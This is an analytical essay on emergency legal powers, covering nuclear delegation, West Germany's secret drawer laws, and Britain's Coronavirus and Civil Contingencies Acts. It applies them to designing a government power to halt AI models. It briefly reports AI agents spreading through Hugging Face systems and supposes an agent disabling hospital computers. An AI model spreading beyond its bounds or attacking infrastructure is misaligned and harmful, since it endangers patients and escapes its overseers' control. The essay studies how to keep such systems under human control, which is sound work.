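Some of the reasons for delegating nuclear authority also apply to AI. Feaver and Geers compare nuclear weapons with cyberattacks, which are also fast and surprising and need specialists to handle them. They note that damage is often done before a commander can prepare a response, so some automation of defence is inevitable. OpenAI's automatic halts have the same rationale. Communications could also fail if an AI system had broken into the networks officials would use to order a shutdown.

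Delegating defensive measures is easier to justify than delegating counterattacks, because staff can isolate malicious code without knowing who sent it but need to identify the attacker before they retaliate. Similarly, an engineer can halt an AI model before anyone knows whether misuse or loss of control caused the incident. Breaking into another country's computers to disable a copy of the model would be much closer to a nuclear counterattack, so the authority to order it should stay with senior officials.

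Halting a model differs from a nuclear strike because a developer can usually restart the model, so a mistaken halt does far less damage. If a mistake in the invented example causes 5 units of harm instead of 500, the expected harm is only 0.41 units with the loose checks, compared with 0.70 with the very strict ones. But if false alarms came once a year instead of once a century, the total with loose checks would go back up to 1.4. Frequent needless halts of a model that hospitals rely on could therefore make delegation harmful even though every halt was temporary.

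AI incidents may also leave more time than a missile attack. In July the agents took hours to spread through Hugging Face's systems, and everyone at OpenAI could be reached. A government could let a duty officer order a short halt when there are only minutes to act, and end that authority as soon as a more senior official could be reached, as Eisenhower did with his commanders. The officer should not treat a developer's failure to answer the phone as proof that it has lost control of its model.

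## West Germany's secret emergency ordinances

In the 1960s, officials in West Germany's interior ministry drafted emergency ordinances that no German government had the power to issue. The American president, by contrast, had the power to give his commanders the permission they held in those years. The West German officials kept their drafts secret until East Germany published a number of them in May 1966. West Germans called them *Schubladengesetze*, or drawer laws. In 1968 parliament wrote emergency powers into the constitution instead, so West Germany offers a comparison of secret preparation with public law in the same country.

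### What the constitution of 1949 left out

West Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, had no general emergency power because its framers remembered Article 48 of the 1919 Weimar constitution. That article had given the president almost dictatorial powers, which did much to undermine German democracy before Hitler came to office. The historian Martin Diebel gives this reason in the introduction to *Die Stunde der Exekutive* ("The Hour of the Executive"), his study of the interior ministry, which Germany's federal agency for civic education (bpb) has put online.

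The framers of West Germany's Basic Law knew that the country would need some provision for emergencies. According to a 1965 report by the legal committee of the Deutscher Bundestag, the elected chamber of parliament, they first considered letting the government issue decrees but dropped the idea. Schultes adds in *Zur Diskussion über die Notstandsgesetzgebung* that they regarded the Basic Law as provisional. They left emergencies to the final constitution that Germany was to adopt after a peace treaty.

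A few narrow powers remained. Article 37 covered conflicts between the federation and the states, Article 81 applied when the Bundestag could not pass laws, and Article 91 gave the government police powers against threats to the democratic order. In 1960 the government told the Bundestag that these powers would not be enough in a severe crisis without the rights the occupying powers had kept.

### The rights the Allies kept

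Under the Occupation Statute of 1949, the United States, Britain and France could take back full authority if they thought it essential for security or for the democratic order. A revised treaty ended that general right in 1955 (Hillgruber 2021, *Die Notstandsverfassung von 1968*). The three powers kept only their existing rights to protect their troops in West Germany. These rights would lapse once German authorities had the legal powers to protect the troops themselves, including against serious public disorder.

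Under the treaty, the Allies had to consult the West German government about using these rights, unless the military situation prevented it, and needed its agreement that the circumstances called for such measures. West German politicians sometimes made the rights sound wider than this. In May 1966 the Social Democrat Helmut Schmidt, later chancellor, told parliament that the Allies' powers were unlimited and that no German body could control them (Deutscher Bundestag, *44. Sitzung*, 1966). He was right about parliament and the courts, neither of which could overturn what the Allies did.

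A scandal in 1963 showed how German officials could exploit this. The domestic intelligence service had no legal power of its own to open letters or tap telephones, so since 1956 it had been asking the Allies to do so under their reserved rights and pass on the results. According to Hillgruber, some of these cases had nothing to do with Allied security, so the rights did not cover them. Critics accused the US Commerce Department of similarly using export law in June 2026 for a purpose it was not meant for.

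### The ministry's drafts

By about 1960 the interior ministry was preparing ordinances for war and internal crisis. It expected parliament to give the government the power to issue emergency decrees later, and wanted the texts ready. Like the draft orders held for American presidents, the ordinances needed only to be issued, but the power to issue them depended on a constitutional amendment that had not passed.

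Suppose war had broken out in 1965 and the minister had issued an ordinance letting the police hold suspects for weeks without a judge. The Basic Law did not let the police hold anyone on their own authority beyond the end of the following day, so a court should have struck the ordinance down. The minister's only alternative would have been to act on behalf of the Allies. Schultes accepted that in a war the Allies could ask the government to carry out emergency measures without parliament or the courts, even in breach of particular constitutional rules, but he denied that the government could use the Allies' rights to change the constitution through drawer laws.

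The drafts covered the administration of justice, additions to the criminal law, economic offences, and the powers of the domestic intelligence service and the federal criminal police. In *Die unheimliche Macht der Exekutive*, a review of Diebel's book, Lamprecht (2019) says officials considered arrests without a judge and "special internment camps", and were willing to give up the right to strike and the freedom of the press. The review is a polemic that covers two decades of planning in a few paragraphs, so some of these ideas may never have reached a finished ordinance.

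The government refused to disclose all the drafts even after the leak, so its critics could not find out how many there were. Wolfram Dorn, a Free Democrat who had taken part in talks with the interior minister, estimated that about 80 per cent of the material in the drawers had nothing to do with purely military matters. He told the Bundestag that much of it had never needed to be secret.

Only a few people knew of the "V-Buch", a secret book that the ministry prepared along with the drafts. Some state officials also had to know about the plans, because the states would have helped carry them out. Parliament did not debate the texts, and citizens knew nothing of them.

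Most of the officials had trained as lawyers, but their training seems to have done little to restrain them. Diebel found that their immediate superiors rarely raised doubts about sensitive points in the emergency legislation. Disputes with other ministries were more common. According to Lamprecht, the officials knew that the Federal Court of Justice gave democratic freedoms more weight than they wanted, and planned to get round this by emergency ordinance. Many had begun their careers under the Nazis, when no functioning parliament held administrators to account. Diebel thinks they were mostly trying to preserve order, not to fight democracy, but that motive is also a reason to have someone outside the ministry check such drafts.

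East Germany's secret police obtained some of the texts and published them to embarrass the West German government. The ministry had to admit that they were genuine, and a Frankfurt publisher soon published the drafts as a book. The Humanistische Union, a civil liberties group, asked the federal prosecutor to investigate the responsible officials and politicians for treason against the constitution. It suspected that they meant to use the ordinances with Allied authorisation if parliament refused to act. The government could answer that it was waiting for an amendment, but keeping some of the drafts secret weakened that answer.

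### The dispute of the 1960s

Interior Minister Paul Lücke promised in May 1966 that parliament would debate the drawer laws once a constitutional amendment had created the legal basis for them. Dorn wanted parliament to start debating most of them as soon as the government introduced the amendment, because secrecy had caused much of the public's distrust. Dorn's timing was better, because legislators can hardly judge how much power to grant if they haven't seen what officials plan to do with it.

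The best argument for the amendment came from Carl Otto Lenz, a Christian Democrat who reported on it for the legal committee. *In Support of the Emergency Laws* (Lenz 1968) argues that defeating the bill would not stop the government from taking precautions. "It just means that there will be no legal foundation for them," Lenz said, and nobody would know what they looked like. He asked whether a chancellor would then treat his oath to protect the people from harm as a licence to do whatever seemed necessary. The drawer laws supported his prediction, because officials had prepared for an emergency without a legal basis.

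They also strengthened his opponents' case, since critics could reasonably ask why anyone should trust officials with constitutional ordinances if they had secretly drafted unconstitutional ones. A petition by the Humanistische Union had gathered 1,200 signatures by mid-December 1964, including 712 from university teachers and 201 from judges and lawyers (Humanistische Union, *Der Aufruf der Humanistischen Union gegen die Notstandsgesetze*, 1965). Trade unions feared that the government would use compulsory labour to break strikes. Students compared the amendment to the Enabling Act of 1933, which had let Hitler make laws without parliament. The philosopher Karl Jaspers warned that it could let someone set up a dictatorship in a single act.

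Jürgen Seifert, a Social Democrat who opposed the plans, called the emergency laws "enabling acts with a time fuse" because they granted powers but left open when those powers would begin. The description fits any dormant statute. The important question is then who decides that the conditions for an emergency exist, as Humanistische Union's *Gefahren der Notstandsgesetzgebung* pointed out in 1963.

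Some opponents preferred to leave the power with the Allies because they had longer democratic traditions and their officials had not served Hitler. The constitutional lawyer Hans-Ulrich Evers took this argument seriously but still favoured a German law, because German legislators and courts could then control how officials used the power.

Hillgruber calls much of the protest demagogic. The comparison with 1933 was indeed wrong about the text parliament finally passed, but the successive drafts show that it was less far-fetched in 1960.

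| Draft | Who could make emergency law | Could the government act alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Interior Minister Schröder, 1960 | The government, once the Bundestag had declared an emergency | Yes, with wide power to restrict rights |
| Interior Minister Höcherl, 1962 | An emergency committee of 30 legislators if the Bundestag could not act | Yes, if the situation required immediate action |
| Legal committee, 1965 | A stronger version of that committee | Yes, as a last resort, using bills the committee had approved in secret |
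| Interior Minister Lücke, 1967 | The joint parliamentary committee | No |

The 1965 draft would have let the government apply an unpublished drawer law if the committee had approved it beforehand and neither the Bundestag nor the committee could function. This was an improvement on drafts that only officials had approved. But Evers objected, as Schultes reports, that citizens and judges would not know what law the government was applying, so the courts could not control it. He thought even a traditional decree power would be better, since decrees are provisional and need parliament's approval afterwards. He proposed instead that the approved laws take effect as temporary ordinances, which officials would have to stop applying if parliament or the committee withheld its consent.

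The Social Democrats had refused to give the 1965 draft the votes it needed, and the decree power disappeared after they entered government in December 1966. They were under pressure from their own deputies. *Kooperationsbeispiele*, a historical account of how the coalition worked, reports that 62 of the party's 202 deputies supported a list of objections in June 1967, and that the number rose above 90 during the year.

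Lenz told parliament that the committees had heard 42 statements in 45 hours of public hearings. *Kooperationsbeispiele* finds that the members were hardly willing to change their basic plan by then. Outsiders' influence is therefore easier to see in the final text than in the hearings, since parliament added a guarantee of the right to strike to reassure the unions. Ulrich Preuß, who had protested as a student, later judged the laws relatively harmless and gave the protests part of the credit, which seems right at least for the strike guarantee.

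### What parliament approved in 1968

The Bundestag passed the amendment on 30 May 1968 with the required two-thirds majority. The Bundesrat, which represents the state governments, approved it on 14 June, according to *Kooperationsbeispiele*. Hillgruber gives 16 June, but that was a Sunday. The Allies' remaining rights to protect their troops ended when the amendment took effect.

The most serious emergency is a "state of defence", which Article 115a of the Basic Law defines as an armed attack on federal territory or an imminent threat of one. The Bundestag can find that one exists only if the government asks it to and the Bundesrat consents. The finding needs two-thirds of the votes cast in the Bundestag, including those of a majority of all its members. If the Bundestag cannot meet in time, a Joint Committee decides. Two-thirds of the committee are Bundestag members, none of whom may belong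 to the government, and the rest are Bundesrat members.

If an armed attack has begun and neither body can decide at once, the constitution treats the finding as having been made when the attack started. This solves the problem that led Eisenhower to delegate nuclear authority, but it depends on an event that is hard to mistake. The rule would be much riskier with a trigger as vague as "loss of control" of an AI system.

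The Joint Committee can pass laws when the Bundestag cannot, but it may not amend the Basic Law. Its laws expire no later than six months after the state of defence ends. The Federal Constitutional Court keeps its powers throughout. In peacetime the government must inform the committee of its plans for a state of defence, so some legislators have a right to learn of the plans before they are used.

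Lenz assured parliament that freedom of opinion, the press, assembly and association would stay intact. Freedom of movement, choice of occupation and property could be limited, but not by the government alone. Emergency measures may not target strikes over pay and working conditions. Parliament also added a right for all Germans to resist anyone who tries to abolish the constitutional order, if no other remedy is available.

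Lenz did not mention privacy in that list. The amendment also let the state intercept letters and telephone calls without telling the person concerned, and let parliament replace court review with review by a body it chose. These powers apply in peacetime and need no emergency finding, so they affected more people than the powers that alarmed the protesters most.

### Article 80a and the dormant statutes

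The government cancelled the drawer laws without replacing them as a set, and ordinary statutes took over much of their practical purpose. Parliament had passed seven emergency statutes in 1965, and the cabinet approved seven more bills in October 1967. Together they covered matters such as food, transport, the economy, labour and disaster relief. Evers had warned in 1964 that parts of the earlier bills were unconstitutional. He could identify those parts because the bills, unlike the drawer laws, were public.

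Article 80a controls when officials may use many of these powers. For example, a statute might let an employment office order an engineer to stay at a power station. If the statute refers to Article 80a, the office cannot issue the order until one of four things has happened, even though the statute is public and already in force.

| Route | Who decides | How parliament can end it |
|---|---|---|
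| State of defence | The Bundestag with the Bundesrat's consent, by two-thirds; otherwise the Joint Committee | The Bundestag can end it at any time with the Bundesrat's consent, and must do so once the conditions have gone |
| State of tension | The Bundestag, by two-thirds of the votes cast | The Bundestag can demand that officials withdraw the measures |
| Approval of particular powers | The Bundestag, usually by a simple majority, but by two-thirds for some compulsory labour | The Bundestag can demand that officials withdraw the measures |
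| Alliance decision | A body of an alliance such as NATO, with the German government's agreement | A majority of all Bundestag members can demand that officials withdraw the measures |

Germany's constitution does not define a "state of tension", but it requires a large majority of legislators to agree that one exists. This is a better safeguard than a vague definition that one official applies alone, as in the AI Kill Switch Act. The alliance route gives less protection because the government can activate the powers without a prior vote, and parliament can only stop measures that have already begun.

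Legislators could base an AI shutdown law on Article 80a, although the article itself covers only defence and the protection of civilians. An accidental loss of control with no enemy involved would hardly qualify as a state of tension. A two-thirds vote would also take too long if an AI model had to be stopped within minutes. Legislators could let an official order a shutdown for the first few days and require their own approval to extend it.

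When Hillgruber wrote in 2021, no German government had activated the emergency constitution. Authorities have regularly used other parts of the 1968 package, such as the surveillance powers and the rules that let soldiers help after floods. During the Covid-19 pandemic, they imposed exceptional restrictions on daily life under ordinary infection law. The long disuse of the defence powers eases the fear that governments would look for a pretext to use them, but it does not show how well the two-thirds rule or the courts would hold up in a war.

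### Three theories of emergency power

The German dispute was partly about whether to write emergency powers into law in advance. American legal scholars took up the same question after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

Bruce Ackerman, in *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), argued for strong but short-lived emergency powers. After a major terrorist attack, the executive could act alone for a week or two. A simple majority of the legislature could then extend the emergency for two months. Further two-month extensions would require majorities of 60 per cent, then 70, then 80. Ackerman also wanted opposition members to control the committees that oversee the emergency, because a government's supporters have little reason to look for abuses.

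A German state of defence is hard to declare but easier to continue, because it has no fixed end date and the government's supporters can keep it going by not voting to end it. Ackerman's expiry clause would correct that. His requirement of a larger majority for each renewal would have been less useful in 1968, because the coalition of Christian and Social Democrats had started with 447 of the 496 voting seats, or 90 per cent. If 90 Social Democrats had joined the opposition, the government would still have had 357 votes, or 72 per cent. It could have won the renewals requiring 60 and 70 per cent and lost only the one requiring 80, after about six months.

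Oren Gross, in *Chaos and Rules* (2003), took nearly the opposite view. He feared that emergency powers written into law would gradually spread into normal government. He would rather have officials break the law in an extreme case, openly admit what they did and accept the public's judgement. Parliament might approve their acts afterwards or protect them from liability, or the courts might punish them, and this uncertainty should make officials hesitate.

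The Hamburg flood of February 1962 fits Gross's method well. Helmut Schmidt, then in charge of the city's police, called in soldiers to rescue people although the Basic Law gave no clear authority for such a large operation. He later said openly that he had not looked at the constitution during those days. The public approved, and the amendment of 1968 supplied clear rules for disaster relief. But Schmidt was rescuing people in public, while the drawer laws would have let officials arrest people, and their drafters deliberately kept them secret. Gross's method depends on officials admitting what they did, and the intelligence service that used the Allies' powers for seven years did not. The method also does little for someone detained for years before the public learns of the case.

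Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule argued in *Terror in the Balance* (2007) that judges and legislators should largely defer to the executive during an emergency, because it has more information and can act faster and in secret. They saw no good reason to think that governments balance security against liberty worse in emergencies than at other times, or that judges would do it better.

Their point about speed has some support in Germany. Interior Minister Schröder called an emergency "the hour of the executive", and Hillgruber, who criticises Schröder's draft, agrees that this is true in practice. But the ministry worked on the drawer laws for years in peacetime, when it had ample time to consult parliament, so the case for deferring to the executive during an attack did not apply to the drafting. When legislators were able to work on the constitutional drafts, they removed the decree power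 and kept more rights intact, and the Allies still accepted the result as sufficient to protect their troops.

The unions, the newspapers and the Social Democrats forced the West German government to give way without a court having to rule on the drawer laws. Posner and Vermeule could cite this in support of their argument in *The Executive Unbound* (2010) that public opinion and elections limit modern executives more than law does. But the government's critics could object to the ordinances only after reading them, and they could read them only because a hostile government's spies had stolen the texts.

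## Britain's draft pandemic bill and its general emergency law

Britain used its prepared text, unlike West Germany, which gave up its drawer laws without issuing them. In early 2020 the government had a draft bill for an influenza pandemic, and Parliament passed a version of it as the Coronavirus Act within a week of its introduction. Officials could prepare the bill without claiming a power they lacked, because Parliament still had to pass it. But the rules that closed shops and kept people at home in England were made under an older public health law.

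### Exercise Cygnus and the draft bill

In October 2016 more than 900 people from government departments, the health service and local emergency bodies spent three days rehearsing a severe influenza pandemic in Exercise Cygnus, which began in the seventh week of the imaginary outbreak. The exercise's report concluded that Britain's plans and capacity would not be enough for a severe pandemic. One of its four main lessons was that ministers should consider "legislative easements", which temporarily relax legal duties that public services can't meet when many of their staff are ill.

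For example, the law normally requires two doctors to recommend that a hospital detain a mentally ill patient. In a bad pandemic a hospital might find only one. An easement would let it act on a single recommendation until the staff recovered.

In 2017 ministers set up a board to improve readiness for pandemic influenza, and its work included a draft Pandemic Influenza Bill. The government did not publish the draft for comment, so outsiders had no chance to ask whether it suited any disease other than influenza. The government also withheld the Cygnus report until October 2020, five months after the Guardian published a leaked copy.

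### Six days in March 2020

Ministers introduced the Coronavirus Bill on 19 March 2020. The House of Commons passed it through every stage on 23 March without a vote on the bill as a whole, the House of Lords debated it over the next two days, and it became law on 25 March. Parliament had three days to debate more than 300 pages. Government lawyers could hardly have written a text that long in time without the earlier draft.

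Much of the Act dealt with the problems that Cygnus had exposed. It let regulators register retired doctors and nurses quickly, simplified the registration of deaths and relaxed councils' duties to provide social care. Many of these provisions took effect only when a minister activated them. Ministers never activated the rule in England that allowed patients to be detained on one doctor's recommendation.

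The government added protection from eviction for tenants while the bill was in the Commons. Planners who did not expect the state to close much of the economy would have had little reason to draft that protection earlier.

The bill already had an expiry clause that ended most of its temporary powers after two years. Under pressure from MPs of several parties, the government also accepted a Commons vote every six months on whether the temporary provisions should continue. If MPs voted against, ministers would have to end the provisions within 21 days. But MPs had to keep or reject the provisions as a package, which weakened this check. An MP who objected only to a police power would also have had to vote against emergency help for hospitals. The Commons voted to continue the powers all three times, and most of those that remained expired in March 2022.

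### Planning for the wrong disease

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry, chaired by the former judge Baroness Hallett, published its first report in July 2024. It found that Britain had prepared for the wrong pandemic. The national strategy, which dated from 2011 and concerned influenza, concentrated on coping with illness and deaths once the disease had spread, and gave too little thought to stopping the spread. Planners had not properly examined a national lockdown before ministers ordered one.

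Eight months before Cygnus, health officials held a smaller exercise, Alice, about an outbreak of Middle East respiratory syndrome, a disease caused by a coronavirus. It raised questions about quarantine and contact tracing that officials did not adequately follow up. They also had not finished implementing most of the 22 detailed lessons from Cygnus when Covid-19 arrived, partly because the government had moved staff to prepare for leaving the European Union without a deal.

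Preparing the draft bill was one of the lessons that officials did act on. A draft bill may be among the easiest preparations to finish, because lawyers can write one without the yearly spending that extra hospital capacity requires. The Inquiry recommended a national pandemic exercise at least every three years, and said governments should publish the findings of each civil emergency exercise within three months.

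AI planners could make a similar mistake. A plan for withdrawing a popular chatbot would assume that the model was on sale to a known list of customers, so it would have been of little use against the unreleased model behind most of the Hugging Face break-in. Planners would find such gaps sooner if they tested each draft against an incident its drafters had not considered.

### The law behind the lockdown

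On 23 March 2020 Prime Minister Boris Johnson told people to stay at home. The instruction had no legal force in England until 26 March, when the health secretary made regulations under the Public Health (Control of Disease) Act 1984. In 2008, after the SARS outbreak, Parliament had amended that Act to give ministers a broad power to make regulations to control the spread of infection. In urgent cases the regulations could take effect immediately, before Parliament voted on them. The Commons debated the first lockdown regulations on 4 May, more than five weeks after they took effect and after ministers had already amended them.

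The Coronavirus Act had its own power to restrict gatherings and close premises, but ministers in England preferred the 1984 Act. The Coronavirus Act was more important for lockdown rules in Scotland and Northern Ireland, because it gave ministers there powers similar to those that already existed in England and Wales.

Lord Sumption, a former Supreme Court judge, argued in October 2020 that the 1984 Act did not allow ministers to confine healthy people to their homes. In December, the Court of Appeal held that it did, in a case brought by the businessman Simon Dolan. By then, ministers had governed under the regulations for eight months without an appeal court ruling on whether the Act allowed them.

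The two overlapping laws also confused the people who had to apply them. In May 2020 the Crown Prosecution Service reviewed the early cases and found that all 44 charges under the Coronavirus Act were wrong. The police had used a power that applied only to potentially infectious people, without evidence that the accused might be infectious. Prosecutors found far fewer errors in charges under the lockdown regulations.

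Drafters of an AI shutdown law should therefore start by listing existing powers. A broad power already in force may be quicker to use than a new law, as it was in 2020. If the two overlap, officials need to know which to use for which purpose, and the people enforcing the order need to have practised enforcing it.

### How Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act works

Britain also has a dormant statute for emergencies of any kind. Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets the government make temporary laws, called emergency regulations, without asking Parliament first. They can do almost anything that an Act of Parliament could do, but only through the following steps:

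1. **There must be an emergency.** An event or situation must threaten serious damage to human welfare or the environment in the UK, or war or terrorism must threaten serious damage to its security. Damage to human welfare includes deaths, illness, damage to property, and disruption to health services, transport, communications or the supply of money, food, water or energy.
2. **The regulations must be necessary and urgent.** The emergency must have happened, be happening or be about to happen. Existing law must also be too slow or too weak to deal with it.
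3. **Somebody must make them and state the grounds.** The King makes the regulations on ministers' advice, or a senior minister does if waiting for the King would cause serious delay. Whoever makes them must describe the emergency and declare that the legal tests are met. The declaration must cover proportion, meaning that the measures are not excessive for the danger, and compatibility with the rights protected by the Human Rights Act 1998.
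4. **The content must stay within limits.** The regulations cannot ban strikes, conscript people or amend the Human Rights Act. They can create only minor offences, such as disobeying an order given under them, with a maximum of three months in prison or a fine in a magistrates' court.
5. **Parliament must approve them.** The government must put them before Parliament as soon as reasonably practicable. They lapse after seven days unless both Houses approve them, and Parliament can also amend or cancel them.
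6. **They end after 30 days.** The government can make new regulations if the emergency continues, but it has to meet every test again.

If a minister made regulations on 1 March and put them before Parliament on 2 March, both Houses would have to approve them by the end of 8 March. Even with that approval, they would lapse at the end of 30 March. People affected could challenge the regulations in court throughout, and judges could strike them down for breaching human rights.

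The UK government's crisis management guide, *The Amber Book* (2025), explains who would write the regulations. The department responsible for handling the emergency first asks its legal advisers whether existing powers would be enough. If not, it drafts the regulations, and the government's specialist drafting lawyers review them. Ministers and officials then settle the wording in COBR, the government's crisis meetings, and normally consult the devolved governments. This is a proper legal review, but everyone who carries it out works for the executive. Outside scrutiny begins when the regulations reach Parliament or a court.

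### Why ministers did not use the 2004 Act

No British government had used Part 2 before Covid-19, and ministers chose not to use it then. Jacob Rees-Mogg, who managed the government's business in the Commons, told MPs that the problem had been known about too early to count as an emergency under the Act. This reading is doubtful, because the Act's definition does not require an emergency to be unexpected, and a disease that was killing people plainly threatened human welfare.

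The second step gave the government a better reason not to use emergency regulations. A court might well have asked why they were necessary when ministers already had the 1984 Act and Parliament could sit and pass a bill within days. Under the government's own guidance, emergency regulations are a last resort for when there is too little time to legislate normally or some practical obstacle prevents it.

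Sumption suspected that ministers chose the 1984 Act to avoid the closer parliamentary control in the 2004 Act. Whatever their motive, the choice reduced that control. The 2004 Act would have required a vote on the lockdown within about a week and fresh regulations every 30 days, whereas the 1984 Act allowed a delay of weeks before the first vote. A government with several emergency powers can choose the one with the weakest checks, so a reviewer has to compare them and ask why officials picked a particular one.

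### Suspending an AI model under the 2004 Act

Suppose an AI agent running in a data centre near Manchester begins disabling hospital computers. The company operating the agent refuses to stop it because the company believes somebody else is responsible. Disruption to health services falls within the Act's definition of an emergency, whether the cause is misuse or loss of control. Regulations could require the company to stop inference and preserve its records. They could also let officials take control of the machines if the company refused, because the Act allows regulations to provide for seizing property.

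A milder incident would not qualify. The jailbreak of Fable 5 did not threaten serious damage to human welfare as the Act defines it, and the Hugging Face break-in probably did not either. British ministers would therefore need to show far more than the US Secretary of Homeland Security would under the Kill Switch Act.

Ministers would also have to show that the order was urgent and that no lesser measure would be enough. If the company agreed to stop the agent voluntarily, the regulations would probably be unnecessary. If isolating one data centre was enough, an order against every copy of the model would be disproportionate. A new AI shutdown statute might make the 2004 Act harder to use, because ministers could no longer argue that existing law was too weak.

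| | A prepared bill | Regulations under the 2004 Act |
|---|---|---|
| What officials can prepare | The whole text | The text, but not the findings about the emergency |
| When it takes effect | After both Houses pass it; six days after introduction in 2020 | As soon as the King or a senior minister makes the regulations, unless they set a later time |
| When Parliament votes | Before it takes effect | Within seven days of receiving the regulations |
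| How long it lasts | As long as Parliament decides; two years for most temporary powers in 2020 | At most 30 days, unless the government makes new regulations |
| Maximum penalty | Whatever Parliament decides | Three months in prison or a magistrates' fine |
| Best use in an AI emergency | Longer-term rules on restarting models or compensating users | An immediate suspension |

A bill would be too slow to stop agents that spread within hours, as those in July did. The government would do better to draft emergency regulations now, with blanks for the facts, and have its lawyers check them. But a minister who signed such a draft unchanged might struggle to defend it, because the Act requires each provision to suit the actual emergency.

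### When the developer and its servers are abroad

If the same agent were running in Virginia, a British order would probably not stop it. Parliament can pass laws about conduct abroad, but British officials cannot enter an American data centre to enforce them. A fine would put more pressure on a developer with offices or customers in Britain than on one without either.

The government could act on computers and companies in the UK, for example by ordering internet providers to block the developer's service or telling hospitals and banks to disconnect from it. Such measures would help if British users were misusing the model, but would do much less against an agent already attacking from abroad, because it could send its traffic through other computers. Stopping the agent at the source would require the developer's cooperation or an American order.

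The government cited this problem when it rejected a British kill switch on 11 September 2026. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, had proposed amending the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to create a last-resort power to shut down a malfunctioning model. A spokesperson replied that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off" and that blocking models in the UK would not prevent misuse elsewhere, according to LBC's *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack* (2026).

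The reply is correct but does not fully answer the proposal. Clement-Jones wanted to "halt a runaway system before it can compromise our critical national infrastructure", according to TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems*. A shutdown power would do that for a system on British servers, even if it had no effect on servers abroad. *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (Kelly, 2026) reported a related argument that British firms also need to rely less on foreign technology.

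Ministers also worry about losing access to the best models. In early December Business Secretary Jonathan Reynolds warned that legal demands on AI firms could have this effect, and said that having "no one to regulate" was as bad as having no regulation (Nation.Cymru's *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*). He was answering a question about compulsory testing, which would affect developers all the time. A shutdown power that ministers could use only in a grave emergency would be a much smaller burden, and developers seem unlikely to leave Britain over it.

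### Proposed powers over AI companies

In September 2025 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, argued that the government "does not have the necessary powers to intervene in a crisis" involving AI. Under its proposals, as Whittaker summarises them in *Preparing for AI Emergencies*, ministers could demand information from AI companies, direct what they do and restrict access to their models during a crisis. Companies would have to report serious incidents. The government would regularly rehearse its response with the leading developers, a lesson the Centre drew from Covid-19. TIME suggested that the proposals could appeal to other countries with limited jurisdiction over AI companies.

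The Centre slightly overstates the gap, since the 2004 Act would probably let ministers suspend a model on British servers in a severe enough emergency. It makes a better case for a power to demand information. Ministers can use the Act only if they are satisfied that an emergency exists or is about to happen. They may be unable to tell without the developer's records, and the Act gives them no power to demand those records beforehand.

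The Centre wanted these powers in a general AI bill that the government was expected to introduce, though it had not announced the bill's contents. By December 2026 ministers were instead emphasising preparedness and international agreement. Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and plans to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety during Britain's G20 presidency (10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*). The compact could help with foreign servers if it specified whom Britain should contact and what they would do, but the four principles announced so far are not that detailed.

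### The October 2026 work on AI agents

On 12 October the AI minister, Narayan, told Parliament that the government was developing plans for when AI agents cause serious harm (*Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026). The work involves the National Cyber Security Centre and the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. He also promised a specialist capability to respond to major incidents. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) explains that such an incident could move faster and spread wider than the incidents governments are designed to handle.

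Narayan did not specify which legal powers the plans would use, but the existing crisis system can settle who is in charge. According to the UK government's crisis guide, the system applies to every type of crisis, and the Cabinet Office advises the prime minister on which department should lead if this is unclear. Australia could use a similar arrangement without writing a separate AI plan. But the guide creates no power over companies, so the new plans will need to identify the statute that authorises each order they include.

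### The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

The bill mainly updates the cybersecurity duties of essential services and their technology suppliers. Parliament carried it over from the previous session, and in May 2026 it was still in the Commons, according to POST, Parliament's research office. The bill would regulate larger data centres, including those of foreign operators that provide the service in the UK. Mondaq's *The Cyber Security And Resilience Bill* puts the threshold at one megawatt of computing equipment for most data centres, and ten megawatts for those a company runs only for its own use.

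Regulated organisations would have to give notice of a serious incident within 24 hours of becoming aware of it and send a fuller report within 72 hours. That is much faster than California requires. Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) reports that the duty would also cover significant security breaches that had not yet disrupted a service. But like California's deadline, these time limits would start only when somebody recognised the incident.

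On 19 October the government proposed an amendment on AI, with consultation and more detailed rules to follow (Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*). Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, warned that ministers could inspect foreign developers, make them test their models and penalise those that refused. A developer might be covered as a critical supplier if, for example, an energy company used its model. Miller, whose company monitors AI agents, by contrast considers the amendment too weak. In *Cyber security*, he says it would let the government gather information after an incident caused by a "loss of oversight or control" of an agent, but reporting near misses would remain voluntary.

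Both readings may be partly right, because a power to investigate can cover many companies without letting anyone stop a model. The clause does not create a kill switch under either reading. Smith also feared that Parliament would have only one real chance to examine the clause, on 26 October. MPs did debate the bill again on 24 November, but when Chi Onwurah asked the minister for an example of what the clause would catch, he said he might have to write to her, which makes it hard for legislators to judge the trigger.

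Another part of the bill may be more useful in an emergency. It would let the government issue directions where there is "a risk to national security interests", in the words of an August amendment in UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026). Depending on the final wording, ministers might be able to direct a regulated data centre or cloud provider to isolate a dangerous system. They would find it harder to direct a developer that the bill did not regulate.

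As of early December the bill was not yet law. The Lords were due to consider the Commons' changes on 7 December.

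## How an AI emergency plan could be legally reviewed before use

British lawyers can check draft emergency regulations against the tests in the Civil Contingencies Act. A lawyer reviewing an American order to stop an AI model has no comparable list of tests and may find no statute that supports the order. The review can still start long before an emergency, because questions such as who may sign an order and when it ends usually have the same answers whatever the incident.

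### Who can see an unused plan

In the United States, the Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) has the widest formal role. It checks executive orders before their release and, according to the Department of Justice's *Office of Legal Counsel*, also reviews substantive proclamations and memoranda. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 0.25 General functions* (2010) requires it to advise on orders and proclamations before they go to the president.

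The Office of Legal Counsel can review an emergency plan before an emergency occurs. In *Proposed Executive Order Entitled "Federal Regulation"*, the office reviewed a proposed order on how agencies write regulations. It concluded that the order was generally within the president's constitutional authority and did not take over functions that Congress had given to particular agencies.

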